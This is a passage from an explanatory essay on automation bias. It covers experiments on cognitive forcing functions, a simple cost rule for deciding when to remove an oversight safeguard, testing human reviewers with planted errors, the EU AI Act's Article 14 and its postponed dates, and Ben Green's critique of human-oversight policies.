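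A label can also increase use of an algorithm without giving users control over it, as the "learning" label did in *Preventing algorithm aversion*. Once the advice was accurate enough, further improvements increased the use of labelled algorithms more than unlabelled ones. The label may therefore have helped people respond to real progress, which is better than just raising their trust.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

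Other remedies, called cognitive forcing functions, are meant to make people think before they follow a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online participants. The participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about 75 per cent of the time.

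In the comparison designs, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, and one version also showed a note when the AI was uncertain. The forcing designs made people give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
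| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs prevented a quarter of the cases in which people followed wrong advice, but people using them still did much worse on questions with wrong advice than people without an AI. Total accuracy was about the same as with immediate suggestions, apparently because people also rejected more good advice. If a quarter of the questions had wrong advice, a rough calculation from the averages puts accuracy on the rest at about 72 per cent with immediate suggestions and 67 per cent with forcing designs.

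Deciding first did no better than waiting or clicking, so slowing people down may matter more than making them commit to an answer. But deciding first also records an initial judgement that researchers can later use to measure automation bias.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, accuracy in identifying the right ingredient rose from 8 to 29 per cent among people who enjoy mental effort and from 9 to 26 per cent among those who don't. The gap appeared in the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, where the first group improved from 2 to 11 per cent and the second only from 3 to 6.

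Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* gave people only part of an explanation, so they had to work out the rest. In tasks on shortest paths (264 participants) and spelling and grammar (210 participants), this reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation. However, *AI Watchdog* notes that partial explanations worked less well than showing the complete solution. It also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

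The kind of thinking a prompt requires also seems to matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental load. Combining the prompts may not have helped and may even have done harm. Users rated the question about changing a step as more helpful, so a designer who relied on user ratings would have picked the less effective prompt.

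These experiments don't show that people keep thinking harder once a prompt becomes routine. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes Louise David and colleagues' analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. Someone who has to enter an answer before seeing the advice 50 times a day may start entering anything to unlock it.

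The evidence on other remedies is not much better. Chacón Hiriart and colleagues noted in 2022 that studies of algorithm use had mostly measured people at a single point in time. Zara's changed display comes closest to a lasting remedy, because managers used it for whole clearance campaigns. But an average over a campaign doesn't show whether the effect was shrinking by the end.

### When to remove a safeguard

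A designer who has added a safeguard, such as a compulsory delay, must eventually decide whether users still need it. Suppose that keeping it costs k per month and that removing it loses H per month if the bias persists. If q is the probability that the bias has faded, the expected monthly loss from removal is (1 − q)H. Removal makes sense only when this is less than k, which means when

q > 1 − k/H

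With k = 2 and H = 20, removing the safeguard is worthwhile only if q, the probability that the bias has gone, is above 0.9. A designer who is 80 per cent sure that the bias has gone should keep the safeguard, because removing it loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average and saves only 2. If H is no larger than k, the safeguard isn't worth keeping even if the bias is certain to last.

H should include only the harm that the safeguard prevents. Suppose that a system produces 1,000 outputs a month, 20 of them wrong, and that a 30-second delay reduces the share of wrong outputs that people follow from 64 to 48 per cent, as the forcing designs did. The delay takes up 500 minutes a month and prevents 3.2 errors. If each error wastes 100 minutes, H is 320 and the designer should remove the delay whatever the value of q. If each error wastes 1,000 minutes, H is 3,200 and q must be above 0.84. (These figures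 leave out any good advice that the delay leads people to reject.)

The starting value of q depends on the cause of the bias. Wrong expectations may well have faded after months of visible results, so q could be high. For inattention to rare errors, q should be low, since practice doesn't seem to remove the inattention. When a bias depends on incentives, q should rise only if the rules have changed. A system update should lower q for a while, because users' knowledge of when to trust the system may be out of date.

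A designer who is unsure whether the bias has gone can remove the safeguard from a random tenth of cases for a month. With k = 2, H = 20 and q = 0.5, this trial loses 1 on average and saves 0.2, a net loss of 0.8. If the trial reveals whether the bias has gone, the designer has an even chance of being able to remove the safeguard everywhere and save 2 in each later month. The expected saving is 1 a month, which exceeds the trial's net loss in the first month after it ends. This works only where errors during the trial would be tolerable. In medicine or aviation, simulated cases would be safer.

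### Testing with known answers

To find out whether a bias has faded, a designer can slip cases with known answers into users' ordinary work. Some should contain wrong outputs and others correct ones, because a user who rejects everything will catch every planted error. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses four scores for this:

- following correct advice;
- overriding correct advice;
- following wrong advice;
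- overriding wrong advice.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that agreeing with an AI doesn't always mean relying on it, because the person may have reached the same answer alone. Recording people's answers before they see the AI's helps to separate the two, although they may have learnt those answers from the AI earlier.

Each test updates q by Bayes' rule. Suppose q starts at 0.5 and users accept 30 per cent of planted errors if the bias persists and 5 per cent if it has faded. Users are then about 1.36 times (0.95/0.70) as likely to catch an error if the bias has faded as if it persists. Eight catches in a row raise q to 0.92, above the 0.9 required in the earlier example. One accepted error is six times as likely if the bias persists, so it lowers q from 0.92 to 0.66. Users would then have to catch six more errors in a row to bring q back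 above 0.9.

Designers should spread the planted-error tests over weeks, since catching eight errors in one morning may only show that users were alert that day. They should also run the tests with safeguards such as a compulsory delay switched off, because the delay may be the reason users catch the errors.

Tests can mislead designers when users recognise them, which may happen because planted errors are cruder than real ones or arrive on a predictable schedule, such as every Monday. Suppose that users recognise every test and catch 95 per cent of the planted errors whether or not they still have the bias. Eight catches are then no evidence about the bias, and q should stay at 0.5. A designer who doesn't know that users recognise the tests will calculate q as 0.92 and remove the safeguard, losing 10 a month on average to save 2. If users recognise half of the tests, eight catches should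 raise q only to about 0.76.

Even well-disguised tests can change what they measure. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the designer plants errors in 2 per cent of them, users will see errors about 20 times as often as they would without the tests. People find common targets more easily than rare ones, so users may pass because the tests make errors more common, then start missing errors again when the tests stop. In that case the tests are a safeguard, and the designer should apply the removal rule to them too.

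### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is one of the few laws to mention automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or assessing creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

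Awareness mainly corrects wrong expectations. Participants in the tissue experiments estimated the AI's error rate quite accurately but still repeated its errors after it was gone. Awareness also doesn't help a clerk whose daily target leaves no time for review. Article 26 of the Act partly addresses such conditions by requiring organisations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch, and it doesn't name the opposite problem of rejecting good advice.

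For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer independently misses 40 per cent of false matches, both will miss only 16 per cent. But if the same misleading resemblance fools both, they could both miss close to 40 per cent. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer may add less protection than they would if the two reviewers' errors were independent.

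These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Providers therefore have more than a year to test whether experienced overseers catch errors, which is far longer than almost any experiment on reliance has lasted.

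### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that they rely on people to judge reliably when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests people cannot do. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

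A rule requiring human review is meant to reduce errors, but it could increase them by helping to justify a worse system. Suppose that officials make 30 errors in every 1,000 cases without software, and that a new program makes 50. The agency assumes that human reviewers will catch 80 per cent of the program's errors, leaving 10, so it adopts the program. If the reviewers actually catch 20 per cent, 40 errors remain, 10 more than without the program. The agency would have rejected the program if it had known this.

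Defenders of oversight can reply that people sometimes do catch an algorithm's errors. The hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected many of the scores that were far too low, and the house-hunters in the experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues rejected most wrong suggestions. But both groups had other information to check against, and lawmakers can't assume that every overseer has it.

Overseers may also improve with practice, since much of the laboratory evidence comes from novices. This reply is weaker, because overseers often don't learn which of their decisions were wrong, and professional experience hasn't prevented automation bias in pilots. It would be more convincing if agencies showed that their own staff caught more errors after a year.

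Another reply is that a weak check is better than none. In the invented example, removing the reviewers would raise errors from 40 to 50. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues accept that human oversight can't prevent every accident, but think that well-adjusted technical and human safeguards together offer the best chance of reducing the risk. This is a good argument for keeping reviewers once an agency has adopted a system, but not for adopting a system because it has reviewers.

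People may also want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone to hear an appeal. An official can do that without being good at spotting a program's errors. But under Article 14, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which depends on whether the overseer can recognise when something has gone wrong.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead. Tests with known answers could supply some of the evidence. The agency would have to repeat the tests after adoption, because staff who catch planted errors in a trial may stop catching them after months of correct outputs.
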